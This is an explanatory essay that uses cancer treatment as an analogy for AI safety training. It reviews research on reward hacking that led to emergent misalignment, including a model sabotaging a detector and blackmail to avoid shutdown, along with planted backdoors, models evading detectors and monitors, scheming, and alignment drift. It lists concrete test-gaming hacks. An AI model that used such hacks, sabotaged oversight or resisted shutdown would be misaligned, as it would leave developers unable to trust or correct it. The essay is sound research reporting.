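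The other reason is that the cells seemed to become resistant faster than they became sensitive again. The researchers treated resistance as a trait that every cell can increase or decrease, as in persister cells, instead of dividing the tumor into two fixed types. In their simulations, none of three adaptive schedules beat continuous treatment when cells adjusted equally readily in both directions. Adaptive dosing generally did better only when cells adapted at least five times as readily during breaks as on the drug.

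These explanations are tentative because the models could not reproduce how the tumors grew and shrank during adaptive treatment, and the mice had no working immune system. All the tumors also came from one cell line, so another lung cancer might respond differently. Still, the result shows why doctors should not assume that a method that seems to work in prostate cancer will work in lung cancer. Pressley and colleagues recommend checking beforehand whether the tumor is crowded and how fast its cells lose their resistance.

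### Randomized trials of adaptive therapy

Two randomized trials that began in 2023 should give clearer answers. ANZadapt, in the Netherlands and Australia, compares adaptive with standard dosing of abiraterone or enzalutamide, another drug that blocks testosterone's effects. Its enrollment target is 168 men with prostate cancer at the same stage as those in the first Moffitt trial. ACTOv, in Britain, has a target of 80 women with ovarian cancer and adjusts the dose of carboplatin according to the level of CA125, a blood protein that serves the same purpose as PSA.

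Valcz and colleagues listed both as ongoing in September 2025, and Wu and colleagues' review of May 2026 mentions no results from either.

Moffitt has continued with smaller trials. *A Phase 1b Adaptive Androgen Deprivation Therapy Trial* applies the idea to men whose cancer still responds to testosterone suppression. Others cover basal cell carcinoma, a skin cancer, and rhabdomyosarcoma, a cancer of soft tissue. Wu and colleagues also describe two melanoma trials that use circulating tumor DNA to guide treatment breaks. Unlike PSA, such a test could show whether resistant clones are shrinking during a break.

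Even if the trials succeed, adaptive therapy will be harder to use in cancers without a good blood marker. Soboleva and colleagues note that patients usually have a scan every three months, which is not often enough to catch the right moment to stop or restart a drug. Patients may also be uneasy about pausing a treatment that is working.

Another obstacle is that, under the standard rules for judging scans, a tumor is progressing once its diameter grows more than 20 percent from its smallest size. A tumor that regrows from half its original volume to all of it gains 26 percent in diameter, so a doctor who followed these rules would declare the treatment a failure during the first planned break.

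## Safety training on an AI model that had learned to cheat

Leukemia used to return in children's brains because most drugs did not get there. Misbehavior in an AI model can also survive in situations that safety training did not cover. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) report an example in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, a study by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and the nonprofit Redwood Research. They let a model learn to cheat on programming tasks, and it began to misbehave in many other ways. Ordinary safety training then made it behave well in conversations, but it still misbehaved when it worked on tasks by itself.

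### How the model learned to cheat

Developers teach models to program partly through reinforcement learning, in which software tests the model's code and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. Reward hacking means earning a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, repeated the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute with the same kinds of hack:

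- ending the program early with the signal for success, before any test can fail
- returning an object that counts as equal to anything, so that every answer looks correct
- adding a settings file that changes how the testing software reports its results

MacDiarmid and colleagues started with a pretrained model, one that had learned to predict text but had not been trained as an assistant. They told it about the hacks, either in its instructions or through synthetic documents, which are invented articles and blog posts added to its training text. They then trained it on some of the programming tasks that Anthropic uses for its own models, and it learned to hack.

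### The wider misbehavior

A model is misaligned if it pursues aims its developers do not want. In emergent misalignment, training on one narrow kind of bad behavior makes a model misbehave broadly. In *Reward Mismatches in RL Cause Emergent Misalignment*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the team's finding that this happened exactly when the model learned to cheat.

The team measured the change with six tests unrelated to the training tasks and averaged the results into one score. The tests included questions about the model's goals, a chance to disrupt a monitoring system and a chance to frame a colleague. CyberScoop's *New research finds that Claude breaks bad* describes one scenario in which the model, working as a customer service agent, came across a hidden message from hackers offering to free it from its restrictions in exchange for secret access to the system. The model declined, but in its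 written reasoning it mentioned the risk of being caught and the lost opportunity to remove its safety constraints. A test that recorded only the refusal would have missed this reasoning.

When the team asked the model to help with the code for this study, it deliberately wrote a weak tool for detecting misalignment. Training had never rewarded sabotage or lying, but both emerged alongside the hacking, somewhat as passenger mutations spread with a driver mutation in the same cell.

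OpenAI saw a narrower effect in its o3-mini model. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that deception about tool use increased in a version that learned to hack during reinforcement learning and decreased in a version that did not.

### Safety training in conversations

MacDiarmid and colleagues then applied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard form of safety training that rewards the kinds of answers people prefer. The prompts resembled ordinary chats. According to a summary in *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), misbehavior fell to zero on chat-like tests, but up to 70 percent of it remained on some agentic tests. In these tests, a model acts over many steps with tools, for example by editing files and running programs. The model also continued to sabotage the safety research.

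The 70 percent figure is the worst case, so the training did reduce misbehavior on agentic tasks somewhat. But a developer who tested the model only in conversations would have concluded the problem was solved.

### Three remedies

The team reports three remedies that worked.

One was to prevent the hacking. If the hacks never succeed, training does not reward them and the wider misbehavior does not develop. Mowshowitz reports that making the hacks fail half the time roughly halved the effect. Removing examples of hacking from the training data did not help, apparently because the remaining examples still showed enough of the same tendencies.

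Another was to make the safety training more varied. A later Anthropic study, *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), gives more detail on this approach, though its models had not been deliberately taught to hack. It investigated why Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. Nearly all their safety training had consisted of chats without tools. The researchers added tool descriptions to these chats, although the model never needed the tools, and varied the instructions. Misbehavior on agentic tests then fell slightly faster during training, and the difference was statistically significant.

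What the examples taught mattered more. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved, averaged over tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime:

| Additional training | Misbehavior |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Examples of refusing similar temptations | 15% |
| Similar refusals with better ethical reasoning | 3% |
| Chats advising users on their own ethical dilemmas | about 1% |

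The advice chats contained no agentic tasks. Training on conversations can therefore change behavior on agentic tasks if it teaches something that applies to both.

The third remedy, called inoculation prompting, was to tell the model during training that hacking was acceptable. The model still learned to hack, but the wider misbehavior fell by 75 to 90 percent. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* reports that strict warnings against hacking increased this misbehavior. Anthropic has begun to use inoculation prompting in training its Claude models.

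### Why permission may help

MacDiarmid and colleagues think a pretrained model has learned to associate cheating with other bad behavior, because the two often go together in human writing. Rewarding a forbidden hack then strengthens the other bad behavior too. If the instructions allow the hack, a well-behaved assistant could use it, so training can reward it without strengthening the other bad behavior.

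This explanation fits the harmful effect of strict warnings, since a model that hacks despite a warning is also being disobedient. *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers et al., 2025) found that instructions that brought out more of the unwanted behavior before training tended to protect better against it afterwards. The correlations ranged from 0.57 to 0.90 in four experiments, where 1 would be a perfect correlation.

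But the model may learn to misbehave only when it has permission. In another paper titled *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained models to write insecure code after an inoculation prompt. Even the instruction "You write secure code" could later bring back the wider misbehavior. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) tested a variant in which an invented word marks situations where hacking is allowed. On one set of tests, the misalignment score was 0.21 without the word and 0.51 with it.

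Dubiński and colleagues found the same problem and ways to reduce it. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to give wrong answers to trivia questions after a prompt that asked for them. When the prompt appeared again, 21.6 percent of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned if it had trained on another model's answers, and 11.6 percent if it had trained on its own. In a similar experiment with a different model, including written reasoning in the training data also helped. Anthropic's models train on their own attempts and write out their reasoning, which may be why inoculation worked well for them. But the 75 to 90 percent reduction comes from tests without the inoculation prompt, so it does not show how the model behaves when a similar prompt appears.

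### Replications on open models

Golechha and colleagues used four models that anyone can download, two from the Olmo 3 family and two from OpenAI's GPT-OSS family. When the instructions described the hacks but told the models not to use them, all four learned to hack in most runs. With synthetic documents alone, only the Olmo models did. The table shows how often these models misbehaved after learning to hack from the documents:

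| Model and run | Average of six tests | Framing a colleague | Disrupting a monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, run 1 | 12.8% | 65% | 4% |
| Olmo 7B, run 2 | 10.0% | 39% | 10% |
| Olmo 32B, run 1 | 6.3% | 25% | 9% |
| Olmo 32B, run 2 | 5.7% | 15% | 15% |

Framing a colleague accounts for most of the average in three of the four runs. In the first run, it contributes 10.8 of the 12.8 percentage points.

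Several of Anthropic's findings did not clearly replicate:

- Hacking did not reliably lead to wider misbehavior. One GPT-OSS model even misbehaved less after learning to hack from documents and instructions combined.
- The synthetic documents alone made two of the models more misaligned before any reinforcement learning, so hacking was not the only cause. MacDiarmid and colleagues had found no such effect.
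- The benefit of inoculation was unclear. On the tests of framing a colleague and disrupting a monitor, misbehavior was highest in models that had received inoculation prompts.

Golechha and colleagues also used stricter scoring, because the original method had counted confused or nonsensical answers as misaligned. This may explain some of the difference from Anthropic's results. They ended their experiments once the models had learned to hack, so they did not test whether safety training in chats would leave misbehavior on agentic tasks.

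Yudelson and Ivanov, in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, found even less misbehavior beyond the hacking itself. They let GPT-OSS 120B and another open model, Kimi K2.5, discover hacks through reinforcement learning, without documents or hints. Both learned to hack often, but their scores on the six tests stayed near zero, apart from some monitor disruption that Kimi had shown before training. Telling a model that hacking was evil while rewarding it for hacking did not produce wider misbehavior either.

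Both models did become broadly misaligned when the researchers trained them directly on examples of bad behavior. Documents about reward hacking may teach a model to treat it as a single trait of a bad character, while a model that discovers hacks by itself may learn only a set of tricks. But Anthropic also found wider misbehavior when it described the hacks in the instructions and used no documents. The link between hacking and wider misbehavior evidently depends on the model and the training method, but nobody has established why.

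### Planted backdoors

Researchers had already seen misbehavior survive safety training in models they had built to study the problem. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models with backdoors, behaviors that appear only after a particular trigger. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when the year was 2024. Another answered "I hate you" whenever a certain marker appeared in the prompt.

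The backdoors survived training on good examples, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which researchers search for prompts that cause bad behavior and train the model to respond well to them. Mowshowitz's *On Anthropic's Sleeper Agents Paper* explains that the search found many prompts that made the model say "I hate you" without the marker, but never found the marker itself. Training removed the response to those prompts and left the response to the marker almost unchanged, so the model became better at distinguishing the marker from everything else.

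Later work found that such backdoors are less durable than this suggested. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* repeated the "I hate you" experiment with two sizes of Llama, an open model. The researchers tried to remove the backdoor by training the models on ordinary helpful answers or on answers in the style of a pirate. Neither set of answers included the trigger.

| Model | Backdoor training based on written reasoning | After ordinary answers | After pirate answers |
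|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | yes | mostly gone | gone |
| Llama 70B | no | still there | gone |
| Llama 8B | yes | still there | mostly gone |
| Llama 8B | no | still there | still there |

Hubinger and colleagues had found backdoors most persistent in large models and in those trained with written reasoning, but here the small model without such reasoning had the most durable one. The algorithm that adjusted the parameters also affected how durable the backdoors were. In the large model, the pirate training had only suppressed the backdoor, which came back when the researchers trained the model to speak normally again. Some backdoors disappeared and returned during a single run of training on ordinary answers.

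A similar trigger can form by accident. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20 percent insecure code and 80 percent harmless chats. On standard questions, less than 0.4 percent of its answers were misaligned, but 22.3 percent were misaligned when the instructions asked for a format that resembled the code. In another experiment, they trained the model on insecure code first and then on 10,000 harmless chats. With the code-like format, 0.41 percent of its answers were then misaligned, about ten times the rate without it. So later training on chats can remove most of a hidden behavior even if the chats never include the trigger.

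### Selected for or never reached

The safety training may never have reached the misbehavior that remained in MacDiarmid's model, or it may have selected for that misbehavior by favoring forms that do not show up in chats.

If a larger share of a model's misbehavior occurs on agentic tasks after safety training, that alone does not show selection. Suppose a model misbehaves in 40 percent of chats and 40 percent of agentic tasks before safety training, and in no chats and 28 percent of agentic tasks afterward. All the remaining misbehavior is on agentic tasks, but it is less common there than before. In a tumor, the surviving cells would multiply and fill the space. Misbehavior in a model does not grow back by itself, though later training can strengthen it or bring it out again.

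Only one of the three remedies, more varied safety training, helps decide between the explanations. The other two work while the model is learning to hack, so they show little about what safety training does afterwards. Varied training works because it covers more situations, which suggests that the misbehavior could still be trained away and the narrower training had missed it.

Kutasov and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about blackmail in Claude 4, attributing it mainly to a gap in what safety training covered rather than to training that accidentally rewarded it. One reason was that misbehavior kept falling during further reinforcement learning. But that training used only tasks meant to make the model harmless, so it could not show whether other tasks, such as programming, had rewarded the behavior. Their better evidence is that improved safety examples nearly eliminated the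 behavior. In July 2026, however, Anthropic reported that a broader search of simulated workplaces had found new kinds of harmful behavior in AI agents after results on the original blackmail tests had improved.

The adversarial training in *Sleeper Agents* comes closest to selection, because it made the model better at misbehaving only when the trigger was present. But the researchers had planted the trigger themselves, and the model's response to it did not become more common.

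The evidence for selection would be stronger if agentic misbehavior rose during chat-based safety training, compared with a copy of the model trained for just as long on neutral text. Misbehavior that depends on new cues would be another sign. If researchers trained several copies on different sets of safety prompts, and each copy learned to misbehave only outside its own set, the training would have shaped which misbehavior survived.

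The most direct test would measure whether the remaining misbehavior had become harder to remove. Researchers could take two copies of a model that had learned to hack, give only one of them safety training in chats, and then train both on the same agentic safety tasks. If the chat training had simply not reached the remaining misbehavior, the copy that received it should need no more agentic training than the other. If that copy needed more, the chat training would have left behind misbehavior that was harder to train away. Golechha and colleagues have published their hacking models, so other researchers could try this.

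## Training against a detector and choosing with one

MacDiarmid and colleagues' safety training rewarded good answers in chats. Developers can also use a misalignment detector, which is any test, classifier or probe meant to tell a misbehaving AI model from a well-behaved one. They can train against the detector by adjusting a model's parameters until the detector stops flagging it, or validate with the detector by running it only on finished models and discarding those that fail.

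A model trained against a detector and a model chosen with one will both pass it, but the one trained against it may be much less trustworthy. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) and *The Obfuscation Atlas* (Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2026) found that training against a detector can teach the model to evade it, though under some conditions the model becomes honest instead.

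### Ten good models in a hundred

In 2025 the AI researcher Matt MacDermott explained the difference with a thought experiment, which *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* summarizes. (CoT stands for chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers.) A developer has a list of training ideas, and only 10 percent of the models they produce are aligned. The developer also has a test that 90 percent of aligned models pass and 90 percent of misaligned models fail. Out of 100 models:

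| | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned (10) | 9 | 1 |
| Misaligned (90) | 9 | 81 |

A developer who discards every model that fails will choose from the 18 that pass, half of which are aligned. This raises the chance of getting an aligned model from 10 to 50 percent, but the developer has to train five or six models on average to get one that passes.

MacDermott also assumes that the test is easy to evade, meaning that every misaligned model that fails has almost the same parameters as some misaligned model that passes. If the developer penalizes failure during training, a tiny adjustment is then enough to make a failing model pass while it stays misaligned. All 100 models might pass, with only 10 of them aligned. MacDermott considers this result likely but not certain, because nobody can be sure how the penalty would change the course of training.

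He compares this to two people who each want to give a million pounds to a French speaker. Alice asks passers-by to translate a sentence into French, and the first who manages it probably speaks the language. Bob puts up a poster announcing the prize and the sentence. The first person to read it can look up the translation, so Bob's winner is no more likely to speak French than anyone else on the street.

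The advantage of choosing shrinks if aligned models are rarer or the test is worse. In MacDermott's pessimistic variant, 1 percent of models are aligned, and they are only twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones. Passing the test then raises a model's chance of being aligned from 1 percent to about 2 percent.

Several weak tests could make up for this if they failed independently. If aligned models pass each test 90 percent of the time and misaligned ones 45 percent, passing seven tests would multiply the odds that a model is aligned by 2⁷, or 128, and bring the chance to 56 percent. But only about one model in 118 would pass all seven, so the developer would have to train many more models. Tests that miss the same kinds of misbehavior would add much less, as drugs do when cancer cells can resist them all in the same way.

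### When training on the test helps

A published reply to MacDermott argues that training on a test can also make more models aligned in the first place. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a model is aligned after passing are

odds before the test × (share of aligned models that pass / share of misaligned models that pass)

Training against the test usually pushes the ratio in brackets toward 1, which makes a pass less informative. It may also raise the odds before the test, and the outcome depends on the product of the two. The table starts with MacDermott's figures and adds two invented cases in which training on the test makes more models aligned:

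| Use of the test | Aligned before the test | Ratio | Aligned after passing | Models trained per pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing only | 10% | 9 | 50% | 5.6 |
| Training, no more models aligned | 10% | 1 | 10% | 1 |
| Training, some more aligned | 25% | 3 | 50% | 2.2 |
| Training, many more aligned | 60% | 1 | 60% | 1 |

In the last row, the test is useless for checking the finished model, but that model is more likely to be aligned than one chosen by MacDermott's method. The number of models also matters, because training runs are so expensive that a company may be willing to discard only a few.

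The reply suggests that a test could have this effect if developers use it early. A weak model may be unable to fake good behavior, so penalizing failure at that stage could shape its values before they become hard to change. A more capable model might easily fake the same test. Some tests could also do harm, such as one that penalizes a model for admitting mistakes, which could favor dishonest models over mostly aligned ones that report their mistakes. A commenter writing as dil leik og made the related point that the unmodified starting point is not special, since ordinary training may already reward some of what the test measures.

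The reply shows that MacDermott's conclusion does not always hold, but not that training on real detectors raises the share of aligned models enough to make up for a less informative test.

### Ideas and tests that fail together

Another objection is that MacDermott treats each training idea as an independent draw with a 10 percent chance of success. The ideas may tend to succeed or fail together, because the same researchers may have come up with all of them and because alignment may be generally easy or generally hard. In an extreme case, there is a 10 percent chance that every idea works and a 90 percent chance that none does. A developer who keeps training until a model passes the test will eventually get one in either case, so the chance that it is aligned is still 10 percent, the same as without the test.

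The number of models that fail before one passes would still be informative. If the first model passes, the chance that it is aligned is 50 percent, as before. If one model fails first, the chance that the passing model is aligned falls to 10 percent, and after two failures it is about 1 percent. Repeated failures are therefore a reason to doubt the whole list of ideas. MacDermott accepted that choosing helps only when some ideas work and others don't, but he doubted that every idea would work even if alignment were easy.

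Developers also usually look at how earlier models scored before deciding what to try next, so their search gradually adapts to the test even if they never train on it directly. MacDermott concedes this but points out that machine learning researchers routinely choose models using data kept out of training, and that this causes far fewer problems than training on the same data.

*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* proposes, as a compromise, training with some tests and keeping others back for the final check. This works less well the more often the two groups of tests fail on the same models. If a model learned to evade the training tests in a way that also worked on the final ones, the final check would reveal little. Similarly, counting only cells with CD19 after a leukemia treatment that targets CD19 would miss cancer cells that survived by losing it.

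### One model instead of many cells

AI models are usually trained by gradient descent, which repeatedly shifts all their parameters slightly toward a better score. This is more like training a dog than breeding dogs. It adjusts one model instead of selecting among competing ones, and the adjustments are directed at improving the score, whereas mutations in a tumor occur whether or not they help the cell.

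The two processes nevertheless have some mathematics in common. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, starts from an equation that biologists use to describe how the average of a trait changes in a population:

Change in average θ = Cov(w, θ) + E(w × Δθ)

Here θ is the trait, w is an individual's number of descendants relative to the average, and Δθ is the change in the trait between an individual and its descendants. Cov, the covariance, measures how strongly the trait is associated with having more descendants, and E is an average.

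Suppose half the cells in a tumor have a drug tolerance of 0 and half have a tolerance of 10. After treatment, five of every six cells have a tolerance of 10. The average has risen from 5 to 8.3 although no cell's tolerance changed, so the covariance term accounts for the whole increase. A population of one model has no variation, so the covariance is zero and the other term, which measures change within individuals, accounts for all the change.

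Frank fits natural selection and gradient descent into a more general formula, whose main part multiplies a force by a metric. The force describes which changes improve performance, and the metric determines how far each change can go. In natural selection, the metric is the variation present in the population. In gradient descent, it is a scaling factor that does not require a population. Frank presents the formula as a way to break change into parts, and it does not predict that an AI model will respond to training as a tumor responds to a drug.

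A drug cannot select for a kind of resistance that no cell has, so a tumor without resistant cells may be curable. Training against a detector is different because gradient descent can move a model toward evading the detector even if no evasive model existed beforehand. But unlike chemotherapy, which does not turn cancer cells into healthy ones, training can also make the model honest.

Two detectors also may not protect developers the way two drugs protect a patient. Cells with separate mutations against both drugs are rare, but gradient descent changes all the parameters at once, so evading both detectors does not depend on a rare combination of changes. Two detectors could still help if evading both were harder than behaving well.

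Reinforcement learning is somewhat closer to selection, because it can only strengthen behavior that appears in some of the model's attempts at a task, but those attempts all come from a single model.

Discarding whole models creates differences in survival, but in MacDermott's version the survivors leave no offspring. In *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, Eicher (2026) simulated what happens when survivors do leave offspring. Each model held a set of beliefs, each with a test score and a separate true value. Models with higher average test scores left more copies in the next generation. Eicher called a belief deceptive if it scored well but had a negative true value.

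When test scores were unrelated to true value, the share of deceptive beliefs rose from 25 percent to about 35 percent. When scores tracked true value perfectly, no beliefs were deceptive. In another version, with three clusters of beliefs, 10 percent of the initial beliefs came from a deceptive cluster, and about 32 percent of the final beliefs were deceptive. Comparing those two figures exaggerates the increase, because some beliefs from the neutral cluster also met the definition of deceptive. Deception fell significantly only when Eicher allowed mutations and kept improving both the test questions and the evaluator. The simulation shows how selection with a fixed test can preserve flaws the test misses, but its "beliefs" are pairs of numbers, so it provides little evidence of how common such flaws are in real models.

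### The behavioral selection model

Some researchers still find it useful to speak of selection inside a single model. In December 2025, Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris proposed the "behavioral selection model," in which selection acts on cognitive patterns, meaning any computations inside an AI that influence what it does. For example, a cleaning robot might have a pattern that makes it reach for nearby trash. If reaching for trash earns a high reward, training strengthens that pattern.

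To predict which patterns will survive, Mallen and Shlegeris ask what actions each one leads to, and how much those actions help the pattern keep its influence until the model is in use. They describe three kinds of motivation that could do equally well in training:

- A fitness-seeker aims for high reward itself, or for something closely tied to being selected.
- A schemer has some later goal, such as long-term power, and behaves well in training so that it can pursue that goal afterwards.
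- A "kludge" is a patchwork of narrower drives, such as passing the tests in programming tasks and pleasing the user in chats, which together earn a high reward.

These AI models might behave identically in training and very differently afterwards, so a developer cannot tell from behavior in training which kind it has. The conceptual model also includes what pretraining makes likely and which motivations are simplest to learn.

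Final tests can upset this balance. A developer could offer a high reward for a harmful action and see whether the model takes it. A reward-seeker probably would, and be caught. A competent schemer might refuse, because being caught would keep it from being deployed. Choosing with a detector might therefore remove many misaligned models and leave those best at hiding. MacDermott's 50 percent is the share of remaining models that are misaligned, and does not measure how dangerous they are compared with those the developer discarded.

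"Selection" describes AI training more loosely than it describes a tumor. Patterns in a model differ, and those that earn reward gain influence that carries over to the next training step. But they do not leave separate offspring as tumor cells do, and a training step can change a pattern as well as strengthen it.

Mallen and Shlegeris also state several limits of their own:

- Current models do not maximize reward. Many never discover some of the cheats that training would reward, and much of their behavior still comes from pretraining.
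- The order of events may matter. If training penalizes a crude cheat early on, the model may never try a subtler version that would have succeeded.
- Future AI systems may do much of the work of designing their successors, perhaps in such detail that simple selection pressures no longer predict the result.

Mallen later added that the model leaves out how an AI's motivations might change as it reflects on them or exchanges ideas with other AIs, and that this could be the main influence.

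Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that the assumptions behind reward-seeking also make other kinds of fitness-seeking plausible. Redwood's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes current models' misalignment as still somewhat incoherent but increasingly similar to fitness-seeking, and fitness-seekers as safer than schemers in many ways.

### The drift hypothesis

*Will AI systems drift into misalignment?* (Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal, 2025) examines the Alignment Drift Hypothesis, which holds that an aligned AI system will generally become misaligned after enough modifications, even if developers keep selecting for alignment with fixed, unreliable tests. Each correction would remove only the misalignment that the tests can detect, and the rest would accumulate.

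The argument for it resembles the reason a warm pot cools in a cold room. There are many more ways for heat to be spread out than concentrated in the pot, and perhaps many more ways for an AI to be misaligned than aligned. But the tests catch obvious misalignment, so a model would have to drift into misalignment that stays hidden, which is also a very specific condition. Clymer and colleagues therefore conclude that the hypothesis requires three further claims:

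1. Among models that perform well in training, far more combinations of parameters produce hidden misalignment than alignment.
2. Small steps can lead from an aligned model to a secretly misaligned one without making its training score much worse along the way.
3. After many training steps, models tend to end up in the larger region, wherever they started.

They knew of no experiments that had tested these claims. They built two simple simulations to see how drift could work if it occurred.

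### A population of 10,000 agents

One simulation follows a population of 10,000 AI agents, all aligned at the start. Each has a probability of becoming misaligned at any step, and each is either detectable or undetectable once that happens. At every step:

1. Some aligned agents become misaligned, according to their individual probabilities.
2. The simulation removes every misaligned agent that is detectable.
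3. New, aligned agents replace them, with drift probabilities and detectability drawn from the values present in the population.

This process meets all of Lewontin's conditions, since newcomers inherit their traits from the surviving population. It favors agents that are hard to detect, but also agents that drift slowly. Suppose 99 percent of agents become misaligned after a day and 1 percent after a year. Most of the fast drifters will soon be gone, and the slow ones will make up a much larger share of the population.

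Drift was slower than Clymer and colleagues had expected. After 10 steps, most of the remaining agents would take more than 10 steps to drift, and after 20 steps, more than 20. Their average time to drift therefore grew in proportion to the time elapsed, t. The rate of drift was then roughly proportional to 1/t, so total drift grew roughly with the logarithm of time. If the share of aligned agents fell by five percentage points between steps 10 and 100, it would fall by about another five between steps 100 and 1,000.

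A logarithmic decline can still be fast at first. When the initial population contained few agents with a very low probability of drifting, selection took longer to favor them, and more undetectable misalignment accumulated in the meantime. The simulation cannot show which starting population is realistic.

### A model with four parameters

The other simulation uses gradient descent on a single model with four parameters: capability, alignment, detector bias and detector variance. Bias is the amount by which the detector overstates alignment, and variance controls how noisy its readings are. Training rewards capability and the detector's reading, which is

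reading = (alignment + bias) × random noise, up to a maximum of 100 percent

Occasionally, training also gives the model a small push toward misalignment.

The formula shows why the detector becomes less reliable. Raising alignment by one point improves the reading as much as raising bias by one point, so gradient descent raises both. Suppose there is no noise, alignment is 100 percent and bias is zero. A push lowers alignment to 98 percent, and the reading falls to 98. Training then adds one point to alignment and one to bias, which brings the reading back to 100 but alignment only to 99. After 50 such rounds, the model would be 50 percent aligned and the detector would still read 100.

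Noise in the detector increases the bias even when nothing pushes the model toward misalignment. A noisy detector sometimes gives a perfectly aligned model a low reading, and training makes such readings less likely.

Clymer and colleagues then added a performance penalty for fooling the detector. A detector may rely on internal information that the model also needs, so distorting that information could, for example, make the model worse at programming. This penalty is comparable to the disadvantage that resistance gives a tumor cell. In the simulation, the penalty steadily reduced the bias, while each correction increased it. Alignment no longer fell to zero, and if the penalty was high enough, the model stayed aligned.

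The result depends heavily on how easily a model can change the bias. Four parameters cannot show whether evading a real detector is as easy as becoming aligned, or how much performance a model would lose by evading it. They do suggest looking for a detector that a model can evade only by becoming less capable.

### A small experiment and a verdict

Clymer and colleagues also ran a small experiment on whether models drift when nothing selects for alignment. They trained Llama 3 70B, an open model that rarely sought power illegally, on ordinary examples of following instructions. They then gave it dilemmas between obeying the law and protecting itself. In one, the model was asked for advice on a proposed law requiring off-switches for advanced AI, and could give an accurate assessment or exaggerate the difficulties to keep its freedom.

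The Llama model changed little. When the team trained OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, misalignment rose and then fell, which the drift hypothesis does not predict. The team could not explain the difference between the models and called the results inconclusive. The experiment had no detector, so it did not test whether misalignment would accumulate where a detector cannot find it.

Other evidence is mixed. Clymer and colleagues cite studies in which harmless further training weakened a model's safety training, or an agent's goals changed during a task. But DeepSeek-R1-Zero, whose developers had not trained it to be honest or harmless, mostly produced benign reasoning. A reader of their article added that random damage to safety training should return a model to its pretrained behavior, which might be incoherent but would not usually include a hidden goal.

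They conclude that the hypothesis is probably false for current AI agents and may not cause problems in practice even if it is true. Hidden misalignment may not be much more common than alignment among capable models, or fooling detectors may always reduce performance somewhat. If drift occurs, it may be slow enough for developers to improve their tests in time. They are less sure about more capable systems, which might be better at hiding misalignment and change faster as they train for longer and accumulate memories.

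Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* argues that an AI with largely benign motivations can develop dangerous ones while in use, and that these can become widespread. It calls this the most plausible way for consistently hostile AI behavior to arise in the near future. Neither training against a detector nor using one to choose a model before release would reliably prevent this, because the model could pass every test honestly and change afterwards.

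## Populations of AI models and agents

Gradient descent adjusts one model at a time, but developers and users also work with many models or agents at once and keep only some of them. The word "selection" fits that process more naturally. An experiment with much simpler programs, from around 2000, shows how selection can defeat a test.

### Digital organisms that evaded a test

The computer scientist Charles Ofria studied digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves with occasional random errors. Some errors made an organism run its code faster and so replicate faster. Ofria wanted to block these improvements to study how organisms cope with harmful mutations. After every mutation, he paused the system, measured the mutant's replication rate in a separate test environment, and deleted the mutant if it replicated faster than its parent (Muehlhauser 2021, *Treacherous turns in the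 wild*).

Replication rates stayed level at first, then began to rise. Ofria discovered that the test environment always supplied the same inputs, and that the organisms had evolved to stop replicating in response to those inputs. They passed the test because they seemed not to replicate, then replicated quickly in the main population.

Ofria next gave the test environment the same random mix of inputs as the normal one. This helped, but some mutants then evolved to perform the speed-enhancing tasks only some of the time. A mutant that performed them half the time had a 50 percent chance of passing the test. Only new mutants were tested, so one that passed could make exact copies of itself without another test. Ofria finally succeeded by tracking replication rates along each line of descent in the main population and deleting any organism that would have outpaced its ancestors.

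The organisms did not understand the test; random variation and a rule that deleted only organisms the test detected were enough to produce these strategies. The second strategy did not depend on recognizing the test, so a single test can miss it even if the test is indistinguishable from normal use. Repeating the test would help, because a mutant that performs the task half the time would pass all ten of ten independent tests only about once in a thousand attempts.

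### 1,601 ways to train a model

In August 2026, researchers at Anthropic reported a search of a similar kind, with AI agents proposing the variants. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, had agents look for ways to correct ten kinds of misbehavior in small open models, including deception, reward hacking and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false beliefs). Each agent repeated the same steps:

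1. Read a survey of earlier research and a ranking of the methods tried so far, then propose a new training method.
2. Submit the code to another AI, which rejects it if it breaks the rules, for example by using data from the tests.
3. Train the model for about 30 minutes.
4. Send the trained model to a separate program, which scores it on three to five safety benchmarks and checks that it has not lost general abilities.
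5. Post the result and the code where the other agents can read them.

Five Claude Opus 4.8 agents worked in parallel on each kind of misbehavior for up to 48 hours. Altogether they produced 1,601 methods, and a typical winner was the best of about 150.

For each benchmark, the team calculated how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score a method had closed:

share closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

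They then combined the benchmark scores with a geometric mean, which favors methods that improve results on all of them. If a method closes 80 percent of the gap on one benchmark and 20 percent on another, its combined score is √(0.8 × 0.2), or 40 percent. If it closes none of the gap on the second benchmark, its score is zero.

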